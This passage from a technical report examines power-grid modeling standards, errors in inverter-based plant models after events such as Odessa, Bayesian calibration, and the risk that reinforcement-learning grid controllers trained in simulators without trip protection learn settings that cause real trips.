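NERC's point about testing is convincing, because nobody should trip a plant on purpose just to find a threshold that an engineer might be able to read from the equipment. Its alternative is weaker. Generic controls can represent ordinary voltage support, but the trips at Odessa depended on particular manufacturers' protection and control code. NERC's own survey also found that similar plants may have different settings. FERC does not estimate in its reasoning how many plants will be excluded, and they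 are unlikely to be a random sample. For example, one manufacturer with several plants that failed repeatedly in Texas had already gone out of business.

A planner could reduce the risk by combining a generic model with the trip settings read from the actual inverters. The model would still omit anything hidden in the inverters' code, but it would be better than one that borrows every parameter from another plant.

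The exclusion does not apply to developers seeking a new connection. FERC's Order 2023, which reformed the connection process, requires them to provide a validated EMT model, but only if the transmission provider performs an EMT study. FERC confirmed in February 2026 that MOD-026-2 does not remove this requirement. A plant that has not been built has no recordings, so the validation can cover only the equipment, not the finished site.

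### Models that nobody compares with events

MOD-033-3 requires every planning coordinator to compare its system model with the grid's actual behavior at least once every 24 months, both for the steady flow of power and for the response to a local disturbance. Grid operators must supply the data. FERC considered the standard better than its predecessor because it requires system models to include inverter-based plants.

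A comparison every two years will probably find large errors, but a mild disturbance will not reveal a wrong trip setting. The comparison also tests the whole regional model at once, so it can't show which plant's model is wrong. Playback at individual plants would help, and the recorders required by PRC-028-1 will make it possible at many more sites, though not until 2030 at some of them.

### Planning and operating studies

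The three standards due on November 4, 2026 are meant to put the better data to use in everyday decisions. All had passed their ballots by late August, and NERC planned for its board to adopt them in October, in time to file them with FERC.

TPL-001-6 revises the main standard for long-term planning studies. FAC-011-5 and TOP-003-9, which deal with operations, cover how operators assess the behavior of inverter-based plants and monitor them in real time, individually and as a group, according to Mali's *Reliability Compliance Update* of July 30, 2026. They also cover small generators on local networks in aggregate. TOP-003-9 failed its first ballot in May with 40% support, according to NYSRC's *NERC Standards Balloting Summary RRS 310* (2026), but a revised version received 89% in August.

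These standards also affect the exempt plants. NERC justified allowing ride-through exemptions partly by arguing that planners and operators could account for them in their studies. FERC put off deciding whether that was sufficient until NERC filed this last group of standards. If a planner knows that an exempt plant will disconnect in a certain dip, the study can include the loss, but it will still be wrong about a plant that disconnects because of a setting nobody reported.

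On August 19, 2026, NERC's Standards Committee discontinued four modeling projects, which covered the verification of generator models, system model validation, a uniform modeling framework and EMT modeling. They were among twelve projects of low or medium priority that it discontinued so that it could move to a new drafting process, in which it intends to reconsider them. The standards that FERC has already approved remain in force. Texas RE's agenda for August 27 still listed September or October as the expected completion date for the EMT project, but Mali's list of discontinued projects is more recent.

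Mali's *Reliability Compliance Update* of November 2025 explains that the EMT project responded to planners' concerns about inaccurate model data and the need for EMT studies, both before a plant connects and in long-term planning. MOD-026-2 will give planners more EMT models from 2029, but in 2025 most planners still lacked the tools and staff to use them effectively.

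## Which of these model errors can calibration repair?

The recorders required by PRC-028-1 will give engineers many more measurements for calibrating plant models. Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches what the plant did. This can correct only some errors, and a model can match its recordings closely and still contain a serious error.

### A wrong number, a simplified equation or a missing rule

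The easiest error to repair is a wrong parameter value in a correct equation, but even this takes suitable data. Suppose a 100 MW plant has a droop gain of 20 and a deadband of 0.036 Hz, so it cuts its output by 2.1 MW when the frequency rises by 0.1 Hz. The model has the right deadband but a gain of 33. An engineer with one recording of such an event could make the model match by widening its deadband to 0.061 Hz, which leaves both numbers wrong. If the frequency later rises by 0.3 Hz, the plant cuts 8.8 MW and the model cuts 13.1 MW. Recordings of two frequency rises of different sizes would have determined both values. *Observability and Parameter Estimation of a Generic Model* (Odunlami and Netto, 2025) presents a way to find out which parameters of DER_A, the aggregate model of rooftop solar, engineers can estimate from commonly available measurements.

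When a model's structure is simplified, no single parameter value is right in all conditions. For example, DER_A uses a straight line to relate voltage to disconnections, but real inverters do not all follow that line. An engineer can find the line that best fits a given set of voltage dips, but deeper dips may need a different one.

A model can also lack a piece of logic. The models of South Australia's wind farms had no function that counted voltage dips, so no parameter values could have made the simulated turbines disconnect after too many dips.

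An engineer can fit the model to several events separately to help tell whether an error comes from a wrong parameter value or a simplified structure. If the same values fit every event and match the equipment's settings, the structure is probably adequate for events of that kind. If mild and deep voltage dips require different values, the parameters are probably compensating for something the equations leave out.

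If a model omits a protection function, its error can stay close to zero until a disturbance triggers that function in the real plant, and then the error may equal the plant's entire output. To find the omission earlier, an engineer needs the manufacturer's list of protection functions, a fault code that matches nothing in the model, or a laboratory test severe enough to trigger the function.

### Why a better fit can give a worse parameter

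The standard way to include a model's own error in calibration comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, who illustrated it with data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. In O'Hagan's later notation, each measurement z_i is

z_i = η(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + ε_i

When an engineer checks a plant model by playback, x_i is the recorded voltage and frequency, and z_i is the recorded power. The function η is the plant model, and θ contains its parameters, such as gains and delays. The discrepancy δ is the error that remains even with the best parameter values, and it depends on the conditions x_i. ε_i is random measurement noise.

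Ordinary calibration leaves out the model error term, δ. The review *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that fitting without this term forces the model to match the data even if its structure is wrong, which often biases the parameters.

O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, shows this with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, and the true efficiency β is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so it produces 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). The table gives the fitted efficiency and its standard deviation for measurements over three ranges of effort.

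| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the middle column, the true value is three standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and almost seven with 91. More data therefore makes the wrong estimate look more certain. The fitted value also changes with the range of effort, which, as described above, is the sign of a simplified structure.

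Predictions outside the measured range are also inaccurate. At an effort of 6, the machine produces 3.0 units of work, but the line fitted to 91 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4 predicts 3.4. In O'Hagan's other example, an object heats up and then cools. A model fitted only to the early part of the heating predicts a peak temperature of 19.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6, but the real peak is 12.2.

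Including δ solves part of the problem. Kennedy and O'Hagan represented δ by a Gaussian process, a statistical description of an unknown smooth curve. With this term, O'Hagan's predictions within the measured range were good and improved with more data. The estimate of β became much less certain, as it should, but still missed the true value. Far outside the measured range, the data gave no information about δ, so the prediction relied on the fitted model alone.

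More measurements of the same kind can't fix this, because for any θ, some δ makes the sum match reality perfectly. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) describes Plumlee's 2017 remedy, which constrains δ so that it can't imitate the effect of changing a parameter. This reduces the confusion between the two, but it doesn't guarantee that calibration will find the parameter's true value. For O'Hagan's machine, measured evenly between 0.1 and 4, the constraint would give an efficiency of about 0.565.

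In *Learning about Physical Parameters*, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) calibrated a model of a simple machine and recovered the true parameter values only when they had realistic prior knowledge of the discrepancy between the model and the machine. They specified that the loss missing from the model is zero at zero effort and grows as effort rises. An engineer calibrating a plant model can get much of the equivalent knowledge by reading the inverters' settings and asking the manufacturer what the model omits.

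### Twenty dips without a trip

Suppose an engineer fits a plant model to recordings of 20 voltage dips. The deepest dip reached 0.88 of rated voltage, no inverter tripped, and the simulated power is within 1% of the recorded power throughout. The real inverters trip if the voltage stays below 0.80 for a tenth of a second, but the model's threshold is 0.50.

Fitting cannot correct the trip threshold, because the fitting error is exactly the same at 0.50, 0.80 or 0.87. A discrepancy term fitted to the same recordings would not reveal the trip either, because it would be close to zero everywhere.

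The planner might argue that 20 dips without a trip at least show that trips are rare. Assume, generously, that the dips are a fair sample of future ones and that the plant has the same chance p of tripping in each, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no trips in 20 dips is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that the record does not rule out at 95% confidence:

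p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

The plant could therefore trip in nearly one dip in seven. The engineer would need about 300 dips without a trip to lower that limit to 1%, which would take 15 years at 20 dips a year. A firmware update that changed the protection would restart the count.

The recorded dips are unlikely to be a fair sample, because most are mild, whereas a ride-through study is usually about severe faults close to the plant. A thousand more dips to 0.90 would make the calculated limit very small but provide no evidence about a threshold of 0.80. Reading the threshold from the inverters would provide that evidence immediately, unless the manufacturer has hidden the setting.

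### Errors that many plants share

Errors in individual models largely average out over a large fleet if they are independent. Suppose each of 100 plants, rated at 100 MW, has an error in its modeled droop response that is equally likely to be 2.2 MW too high or too low. The errors partly cancel, and the total is typically off by about 22 MW. But if all the models have a gain of 33, copied from the same default, and all the plants have a gain of 20, then at 0.1 Hz above the deadband every model is off by 2.2 MW in the same direction, and the total is off by 220 MW.

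The difference matters more for trips. For example, 50 plants of 100 MW each might be exposed to the same fault. Each model predicts that its plant will stay connected, but there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong and the plant trips. These errors could be independent, or five manufacturers could each have supplied ten plants, with each manufacturer's plants all tripping together or not at all.

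| | Independent errors | Errors shared by manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Average unexpected loss | 500 MW | 500 MW |
| Standard deviation | 212 MW | 671 MW |
| Chance of losing more than 1,000 MW | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| Chance of losing 3,000 MW or more | Practically zero | 0.9% |

A planner who assumed the errors were independent and kept a margin of 1,000 MW would estimate the risk of exceeding it at about 1%, when it is about 8%. Building more plants with the same inverters would not help. The spread shrinks relative to the average loss as the fleet grows if errors are independent, but not if they are shared and the number of manufacturers stays the same.

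Real fleets are somewhere in between. One manufacturer's inverters accounted for most of the solar loss at Odessa in 2022, but plants with the same inverters can have different settings and experience different voltages. Models of unrelated equipment can also share an error, for example if they all use the library's original converter block, which has no phase-locked loop.

In *Data-Driven Modeling of Sub-Cycle Dynamics of Inverter-based Resources*, Mohsenzadeh-Yazdi, Ahmadi-Gorjayi and Mohsenian-Rad recorded how two commercial solar inverters in California, both from the same manufacturer, responded to the same brief voltage oscillations. The currents were similar in shape but different in size. The researchers trained a neural network on the first inverter, then scaled its output to predict the second inverter's current. The mean squared error was 8.1, compared with about 2 when they tested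 the network on the first inverter. Some of the increase may reflect the second inverter's larger current.

Errors shared by many plant models are easier to correct, since an engineer who finds the cause at one plant can check for it in the models of all similar plants.

### Can machine learning supply what the model lacks?

Engineers can train a neural network to predict the inverter model's error, or to replace the model entirely. This is attractive when the manufacturer keeps the controls secret and nobody knows which equation is wrong. The results are good for the conditions researchers have tested, but those conditions rarely include trips.

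*Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy* (Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) keeps the grid operator's model and trains networks to predict the difference between its output and the grid's actual response. The corrections reduced the error by 86% to 88%. After the researchers changed the grid again, adapting the networks with 50 more examples was enough to reduce the error by 77% to 85%.

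The "actual" grid in these tests was also a simulation, a standard 68-bus test system. Its parameters differed from those in the operator's model, including inertia, damping and droop, which was 2.1% in the "actual" grid and 1% in the model. Every disturbance was a sudden change in load, and the published inverter equations contain no protection functions. The networks were therefore correcting the effects of wrong parameter values. That is useful if the correct values are hidden, but it does not show that the networks could predict a trip the model leaves out.

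Each prediction also started from one second of the grid's actual response. An operator may have that data during a slow oscillation, but a planner studying a future fault does not. The inverters at Odessa tripped well within the first second, too early for such a prediction. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that a correction learned under one set of conditions may not remain accurate under others, and recommend testing it on held-out disturbances before using it.

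Mohsenzadeh-Yazdi and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they used field data. They recorded 147 brief voltage oscillations at a 100 kW inverter over a year, then trained their networks on 116 and tested them on the other 31. Their best method had a mean squared error of 1.61, compared with 9.88 for an earlier linear method. Much of the improvement came from giving the network information about the inverter's current just before the disturbance. Without that information, the network could not distinguish between cases where nearly identical voltages were followed by quite different currents.

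They also tested their simplest method on a simulated inverter given the same recorded voltages. Its error was 3.51, compared with 5.72 on the field data, so testing only in simulation probably makes such methods look better than they are. Most of the oscillations had a main frequency between 590 and 874 Hz, and the one shown in detail lasted about half a cycle. The researchers suggest that their models could help prevent unwanted trips, but they did not test whether the models could predict one.

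Some learned models do not cover ride-through. Subedi, Poudel and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Data-Driven Model Extraction and Validation of Inverter Dynamics*, divided an inverter's voltage range into sections and fitted a simple linear model to each. The resulting model was more than 97% accurate against a detailed simulation and ran 6.5 times faster. But it covered only the range in which the inverter adjusts its reactive power to the voltage, and the ride-through logic takes over outside that range.

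Testing at deeper voltage dips cannot show how protection behaves if the inverter that generates the data has none. Mahapatra and colleagues trained a model on one simulated voltage dip and tested it on three others, with the voltage falling to 50% or 60% of its rated value in each. The average error in the solar inverter's current was 1.5%. In their separate tests on a larger network, the simulated inverters had no protection, so a model trained on their data could not have learned protective behavior.

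*Discovering Unknown Inverter Governing Equations via Physics-Informed Sparse Machine Learning* (2026) replaces the neural network with compact equations that an engineer can read. For a grid-forming inverter, it reports an error more than 340 times lower than those of the methods it was compared with. Readable equations make it easier to notice that a trip function is missing, but the method can recover that function only from data in which it operates.

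The best way to get such data is probably to test inverters in a laboratory with the site's actual settings and firmware, using dips deep enough to trip them. A learned model could then reproduce trips that the plant's own recordings would never show. Mohsenzadeh-Yazdi and colleagues suggest that engineers could also use a learned model to detect changes in an inverter's behavior once the plant is running. If the model's predictions suddenly became less accurate, they could check whether a technician had changed a setting or installed new firmware.

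## What does this record imply for controllers trained in simulation?

A learned controller gets its decision rule from machine learning, often through trial and error in a simulator. Researchers have built such controllers to hold voltages within limits, damp oscillations and disconnect customers in an emergency. An omission in the simulator can do more harm in training than in a planning study. If the simulator lacks a trip function, a planning study gives a wrong forecast, but a controller trained in it can learn to take actions that cause the trip.

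### Training by trial and error

Emergency load shedding is a common test problem. After a fault, stalled air-conditioner motors can hold the voltage down for several seconds, and quickly disconnecting some customers lets it recover. *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats load shedding as a series of decisions. At each step, the controller receives the voltages at monitored points and the share of load still connected at the points it controls. It outputs how much load to disconnect, and the simulator calculates what happens next.

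The simulator also returns a reward, a number that scores the result. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (2020), the reward depends on how well the voltages recover after the fault and how much load the controller sheds, with a penalty for trying to shed load that is already gone. The training program adjusts the controller's neural network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Over many simulated faults, it tries to maximize the expected total

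J = E[r_0 + g r_1 + g² r_2 + …]

where r_t is the reward at step t and g is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used 3,500 training episodes and simulations of 15 seconds, with random fault locations, fault durations and loads. Researchers usually test the finished controller on new faults in the same simulator.

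Many papers call these methods "model-free". *Quantum-Embedded Dynamic Security Control using Hybrid Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, contrasts them with traditional methods that rely on exact models. The term is accurate for the training program, which does not need the grid's equations, but every reward comes from a simulator built from those equations.

### What the simulators contain

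Many voltage controllers learn from power flow calculations, which give the voltages once the grid has settled and leave out the milliseconds in which inverters trip. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) trained a controller this way on a 13-node test network. The controller operates capacitor banks and batteries, while the simulated solar plants follow a preset output profile and stay connected at any voltage.

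The most relevant test of model error also used power flow. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues worked with the New England grid operator and trained controllers on deliberately wrong models of a grid with 200 buses, or network nodes. One model had an 8% error in the impedance of a single line, another had a 20% error, and a third had random errors of up to 20% on every line. When tested on the correct model, the controllers still fixed voltage violations in about one step, although power losses were somewhat higher.

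That is good evidence that such a controller can tolerate moderately wrong line data. But the "real world" in the test was also a simulation, with the same equations as the training model. A 20% error in a line's impedance shifts the voltages a little, whereas a model that lacks a trip function can show a whole plant online when the real one would have disconnected.

Emergency controllers need a simulation that follows the seconds after a fault. The 2021 load-shedding study used 0.01-second steps and described its test grid in terms of conventional generators and their controls. PSERC, a US university research center, trained a voltage controller in PSS/E, a standard positive-sequence program, on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses. *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used more than 3,000 buses and 56,000 test scenarios.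 Its controller reduced load shedding by 26% on average and outperformed existing rule-based control in 99.7% of the scenarios. But a synthetic grid is invented, so it has no installed inverters whose settings could be compared with the model.

A few teams have used EMT simulation. *Policy Gradient-Based EMT-in-the-Loop Learning to Mitigate Sub-Synchronous Control Interactions* (Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) recreates a 2009 incident in southern Texas. After a line tripped, a wind farm was left connected only through a line with series capacitors, and the farm's controls and the capacitors set up a strong oscillation. The learned controller reads 0.4 seconds of the wind farm's power output and adjusts a gain in its controls. In the test, a badly chosen gain started the oscillation after one second, and the oscillation shrank greatly once the team switched on the learned controller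 at five seconds.

Here the simulator did calculate the waveform, and its model of the wind farm included the inner and outer control loops that caused the trouble. The published description does not mention trip protection. The team tested the controller only in simulation, on the same network they had used to train it.

### Evidence from real grids

Some controllers trained in simulation are now used on real grids. In the Nagano region of Japan, the local grid company has used an AI system for voltage control since May 16, 2023. Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026) explain in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* that the company's engineers calculated the best equipment settings for a year of past grid conditions and trained the AI to reproduce them. The system now receives live data and gives operators the settings. Operators previously used fixed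 voltage targets calculated for the most severe conditions, which caused equipment to switch more often. Because the system learned from calculated answers rather than by trial and error, it had less opportunity to discover a strange action that happened to score well.

Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a controller that coordinates inverters, batteries and other devices. Engineers tested it in simulation, then with real inverters connected to a simulated grid, and finally at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. They compared the voltage over a day with the controller running to a day without it. Voltage at the site is typically about 5% too high, and the controller brought it closer to normal. The comparison is rough because weather and demand can differ between the two days. Sandia does not name the learning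 method.

Both projects concern everyday voltage control, where a poor action shows up in the measurements and the next action can correct it. They provide little evidence about how a learned controller would affect ride-through during a severe fault.

### How optimization finds a simulator's mistakes

Suppose 100 candidate settings are equally good in reality, and the simulator scores each with an independent random error. A setting picked at random has an accurate score on average, but the highest score is on average too high by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error, or 3.2 with 1,000 candidates. A larger search tends to find better settings, but it also tends to find more settings whose scores are too high.

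Leaving protection out of a model is worse than random error because it always favors the same kind of setting. After the Odessa event of June 2022, the manufacturer of the worst-affected inverters recommended cutting their k-factor from 2 to 1 to prevent overvoltage when a fault clears. The k-factor is the gain that sets how much reactive current the inverters add in a voltage dip. Gravois reported in November that owners had made the change at two of six plants and were planning it or working on it at the other four. The manufacturer had also made 1 the default for new projects.

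The following invented case shows the tradeoff. An inverter's voltage falls by 0.5 of its rated value in a fault, so it injects extra reactive current of 1.0 with a gain of 2, or 0.5 with a gain of 1. The grid has a short-circuit ratio of 4, which means that each unit of reactive current raises the voltage by about 0.25. While the fault lasts, the larger current gives more support. When the breakers clear the fault, the grid voltage returns to 1.05, but the inverter keeps injecting for a moment:

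gain of 2: 1.05 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 1.30

gain of 1: 1.05 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.175

Some inverters at Odessa tripped at 1.25. With that threshold, the inverter trips at the higher gain and stays connected at the lower one. A simulator without the trip function shows only the higher gain's better support during the fault, and perhaps a brief overshoot that barely lowers a reward based on average voltage. Training in it would therefore favor the gain of 2.

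(A low gain is not always safer. ONS blamed Brazil's 2023 blackout on too little reactive support, so a controller that learned to inject as little as possible would cause a different problem.)

The controller that performs best in a fast simulator may not perform best in a more realistic one. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) trained controllers in fast simulators and tested them, unchanged, in more realistic ones. In the fast traffic simulator, end-to-end reinforcement learning had the highest throughput, at 17,439, compared with 17,044 for a hierarchical method. In the more realistic simulator, its throughput was 15,679, below the hierarchical method's 16,132.

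The same work tested a virtual power plant, a group of small energy resources operated as one. In the fast simulator, which treated the whole network as a single node, end-to-end learning led to slightly lower costs than a language model, Qwen3-8B. In a simulator with a real network, its costs were 2.5% higher than the language model's. The hierarchical method had the lowest costs in both. These results are consistent with training overfitting to a simulator, but they do not show which errors were responsible.

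### When the preferred action becomes the worse one

In the gain example, suppose the reward is 0.90 for a gain of 2 and 0.80 for a gain of 1 if the inverters stay connected, and zero if they trip. Suppose also that only the higher gain can cause a trip, with probability p across the faults the plant will face. The average real reward for a gain of 2 is then 0.90 × (1 − p).

| | Simulator without the trip | Real grid, p = 5% | Real grid, p = 11.1% | Real grid, p = 20% |
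|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 2 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Gain of 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The two actions are equally good when 0.90 × (1 − p) = 0.80, so the break-even probability is

p* = (0.90 − 0.80) / 0.90 = 11.1%

Above that probability, the action that scores higher in simulation is the worse one. The smaller its simulated advantage, the lower the trip probability needed to reverse the choice. If the rewards were 0.82 and 0.80, 2.4% would be enough. Late training often consists of optimizing for differences this small.

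Settling the question through field experience would be slow. A plant that had ridden through 20 dips could still have a trip probability of up to 13.9% at 95% confidence, above the break-even point. The harm from a trip may also far outweigh the value of the support the plant would have provided, especially if other plants with the same inverters trip too. If a trip scores −1 instead of zero, the break-even probability falls to 0.10 / 1.90, or 5.3%.

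### A guarantee that fails when it is needed

Reinforcement learning theory has a standard bound on how far a simulator can misjudge a controller. It applies when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the simulator scores each situation and action correctly, but may be wrong about what happens next. Let e be the largest error, over all situations and actions, in the probability the simulator gives to any set of next outcomes. Then

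|V_real − V_sim| ≤ g e / (1 − g)²

where V is the controller's expected total reward. The reasoning takes two steps. The total future reward can never exceed 1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g), so an error of e in the next outcome changes the expected future reward by at most e/(1 − g). This error can recur at every step, and the discounted sum of the repeats, g + g² + …, is g/(1 − g). Multiplying the two gives the bound.

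With g = 0.9, the total reward cannot exceed 10 in any case, so a bound of 10 or more is useless.

| Error per step, e | Largest possible gap | Share of the maximum total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 90 | 900% |

If a particular dip always trips the real inverters but never the simulated ones, the simulator's trip probability is 0 when it should be 1, so e is 1. The bound is then nine times the largest possible gap. Even an unmodeled trip probability of 11.1%, the break-even point in the gain example, raises the bound to 10. Because e is the worst error anywhere, improving the simulator elsewhere does not lower the bound.

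The controller may still perform well, since it may never encounter that dip. If the simulator is exact except for such trips, and the chance of encountering one is at most q, the gap is at most q/(1 − g). If q is 1%, the gap is at most 0.1 out of 10, which is a useful guarantee. But to estimate q, an engineer needs to know which conditions trip the inverters, and the controller's actions can change how often those conditions arise.

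### What the remedies can reach

Researchers have several ways to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. The table shows how each deals with a wrong parameter value, a simplified equation and a missing rule.

| Remedy | Wrong value | Simplified equation | Missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomizing parameters | Yes, if the range includes the true value | Partly | No |
| Training on several models | Yes, if their values differ | Yes, if they simplify differently | Only if a model has the rule and training gives it enough weight |
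| EMT or real-code simulation | No, it still needs the site's settings | Largely | Yes, if the model includes the protection |
| Adapting after deployment | Yes | In conditions like those already seen | Only after a trip |
| Limits on actions | Reduces the harm | Reduces the harm | Yes, for trips the controller would cause, if the limit comes from the equipment |

**Randomization.** The training program draws new simulator parameters ξ for each episode and looks for the controller with the best average result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned control in mobile networks, writes the goal as

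max over π of E_ξ[J_ξ(π)]

where π is the controller's decision rule. This can work on real equipment. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), two teams used it to move controllers from simulation to real particle accelerators with little or no further training.

It could also solve the gain example if the simulator has an overvoltage trip. Suppose the program draws the trip threshold uniformly between 1.2 and 1.4. The peak of 1.30 then trips the inverter in half of the episodes, so a gain of 2 earns 0.45 on average, while a gain of 1 still earns 0.80. The controller learns the safer setting even though nobody knows the true threshold.

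If the simulator has no trip function, no value of ξ can create one. The simulated trips have to depend on the action that causes them. Disconnecting plants at random during training prepares a controller for sudden losses, but if both gains face the same trip probability p, their rewards are 0.90 × (1 − p) and 0.80 × (1 − p), and the gain of 2 still earns more at every p below 1.

Measuring the mismatch between a simulator and its target may work better than training a controller for every possible mismatch. *Sim2Signal* (Lavoe, Yao and Mohanty, 2026) compared 18 remedies for learned traffic-signal controllers, introducing one kind of mismatch at a time. The most effective methods generally estimated what had changed between the simulator and the target instead of making the controller insensitive to it. Except for errors in how actions are carried out, a method that helped with one kind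 of mismatch could fail with another. Traffic is a distant comparison, but the equivalent approach for inverters would be to read the trip settings first and randomize only what remains unknown.

**Training on several models** with different simplifications makes a controller less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Whether it learns to avoid trips depends on how training combines the models' scores. Suppose one model in ten includes the overvoltage trip and always trips at a gain of 2. That gain still averages 0.81 across the ten models, above the lower gain's 0.80, so training on the average selects it. If training instead maximizes the worst score, it rejects a gain of 2, which scores zero in the model that trips. The drawback is that a single faulty model that trips too easily would make the controller overcautious. If every model omits the trip, as all six models in ERCOT's Odessa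 playback may have done, neither approach can reveal it.

**EMT and real-code simulations** can include the control and protection functions that simpler models leave out, but training needs many runs. Shi and colleagues trained their controllers on the 200-bus grid in about 25 minutes, using power-flow calculations. AEMO's EMT model of the Australian mainland takes just under an hour to simulate 30 seconds. At that speed, 3,500 episodes of 15 seconds would take about ten weeks on one computer.

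One way around this is to simulate a smaller grid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Inverter Control* (2024) used a grid of two inverters and one load, and compiled its simulation into libraries to speed up training. Mukherjee and colleagues kept a larger network but ran fewer simulations, using one representative run for all the gains in a preset range. This is reasonable if nearby gains behave alike, but a trip breaks that assumption. In the invented case above, the inverter trips at any gain of 1.6 or more, so a representative run at 1.5 would miss the trip at 1.7.

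Adding protection to the simulator would also require changing the reward to penalize lost output. The current reward is the negative of the energy in the wind farm's power oscillations. A wind farm that has tripped produces no power, so its oscillations would stop and it would soon receive the maximum reward, zero.

Even the EMT models for the Odessa plants left out relevant equipment. Gravois noted that the software update for dc bus imbalance did not require new models, because the models did not represent the dc side. A controller trained on those models would get the same rewards before and after the update, even though the update determined whether the plants stayed on.

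Tests with real inverters can expose protection that nobody modeled. *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* (2022) tested a learned controller this way, using a power hardware-in-the-loop setup. Sandia's engineers also found such tests valuable because their simulations had not captured communication delays between devices. But tests on a laboratory inverter with default settings can't reveal which settings technicians entered at a particular site.

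**Adaptation after deployment.** *Position* (2026) argues that controllers should keep learning after deployment because fixed decision rules go out of date as real conditions change. That suits a grid where firmware and settings change. Mahapatra and colleagues propose a related safeguard for inverter models, which compares predictions with live measurements and recalibrates the model automatically when the error becomes large.

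Adaptation could work well for a gradual change. But if the simulator leaves out a trip, the first large error the controller sees is the trip itself. At a trip probability of 11.1%, a controller would go through eight faults on average before the first trip, and it might then lose many plants at once. Adaptation can also make things worse before that happens, because each dip without a trip at a gain of 2 seems to confirm that the higher gain is better.

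**Limits on actions.** An engineer can forbid gains above 1, which is the most dependable protection against a known danger because the controller doesn't have to learn anything. More elaborate versions, called shields, check each proposed action while the controller is running. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) tested a shield in Grid2Op, a simulator that covers power flows, thermal line limits and generator constraints. Those are the right limits for preventing overloaded lines, but a shield that uses the same incomplete model as the controller would also allow the gain of 2.

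Limits cannot prevent trips unrelated to the controller's actions. An inverter that trips on a 15-degree phase jump will trip at either gain if the fault is severe enough. The grid then needs enough reserve to cover the loss.

### Would conventional control do any better?

Conventional controls depend on the same models. No learned controller caused the trips at Odessa, where inverters had a gain of 2 under ordinary settings. Brazil's operators ran their grid using models that overstated voltage support, and engineers everywhere use simulation to choose protection settings and transfer limits. It would be unfair to reject a learned controller because its training model lacked a trip function while accepting a hand-tuned one designed with the same model.

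Published comparisons usually leave this shared dependence in place. *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems* (2025), for example, designed one controller from the grid's equations and trained another by reinforcement learning, then tested both on the same simulated grids. Huang and colleagues also used simulation for their comparison with rule-based control. Such results can show which controller is better if the simulator is right. If it is wrong but its errors affect both controllers equally, the ranking may well still hold.

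Controllers trained in simulation are probably more exposed to model errors than conventional ones. An engineer may compare a dozen settings, while training can try thousands of actions and keep whatever scores highest. A fixed gain is also easier to question. Someone who sees a gain of 2 on a settings sheet can ask what happens when the fault clears, but a neural network may output different gains in different conditions, and a reviewer has to find the dangerous ones. Conventional rules have also often been used through years of real faults. The advantage of conventional controllers is smaller than it looks where the inverters are new, and it disappears if engineers tune them with an equally aggressive automated search.

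A stronger argument for some learned controllers is that they use live measurements. If a line's impedance is wrong in the model, the measured voltage still reflects the real impedance, and the controller can correct its next action. Controllers can do this without machine learning. Johnson, Summers and colleagues tested a method in which inverters make small changes to their output, measure the effect and move toward the better result, in *Distribution Voltage Regulation Using Extremum Seeking Control With Power Hardware-in-the-Loop*. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of an Advanced Distributed Energy Resource Management Algorithm* tested online optimization, another approach that can use measurements, with real solar inverters and a model of a utility's network.

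A controller that uses live measurements can still depend on a grid model for its design. The controllers in *Leveraging Predictions in Power System Voltage Control* (2025) need only local information while running, but tuning them beforehand requires knowing the matrix that relates reactive power to voltage across the network.

A controller also cannot detect a trip threshold from measurements until the voltage crosses it, and protection that acts in 0.2 milliseconds leaves no time to intervene before the trip. After the trip, an emergency controller can use measurements of falling frequency or voltage to respond to the lost output without knowing why the plants disconnected.

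How well a controller trained in simulation responds to an unexpected loss of solar output depends on whether its training included such losses. *Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency* (2026) reports that its controller handled fault locations that were not in its training, loads from 90% to 110% of normal, and communication delays of up to 0.8 seconds. A test based on the Odessa event would add the unexpected loss of 1,711 MW of solar output just after the fault.
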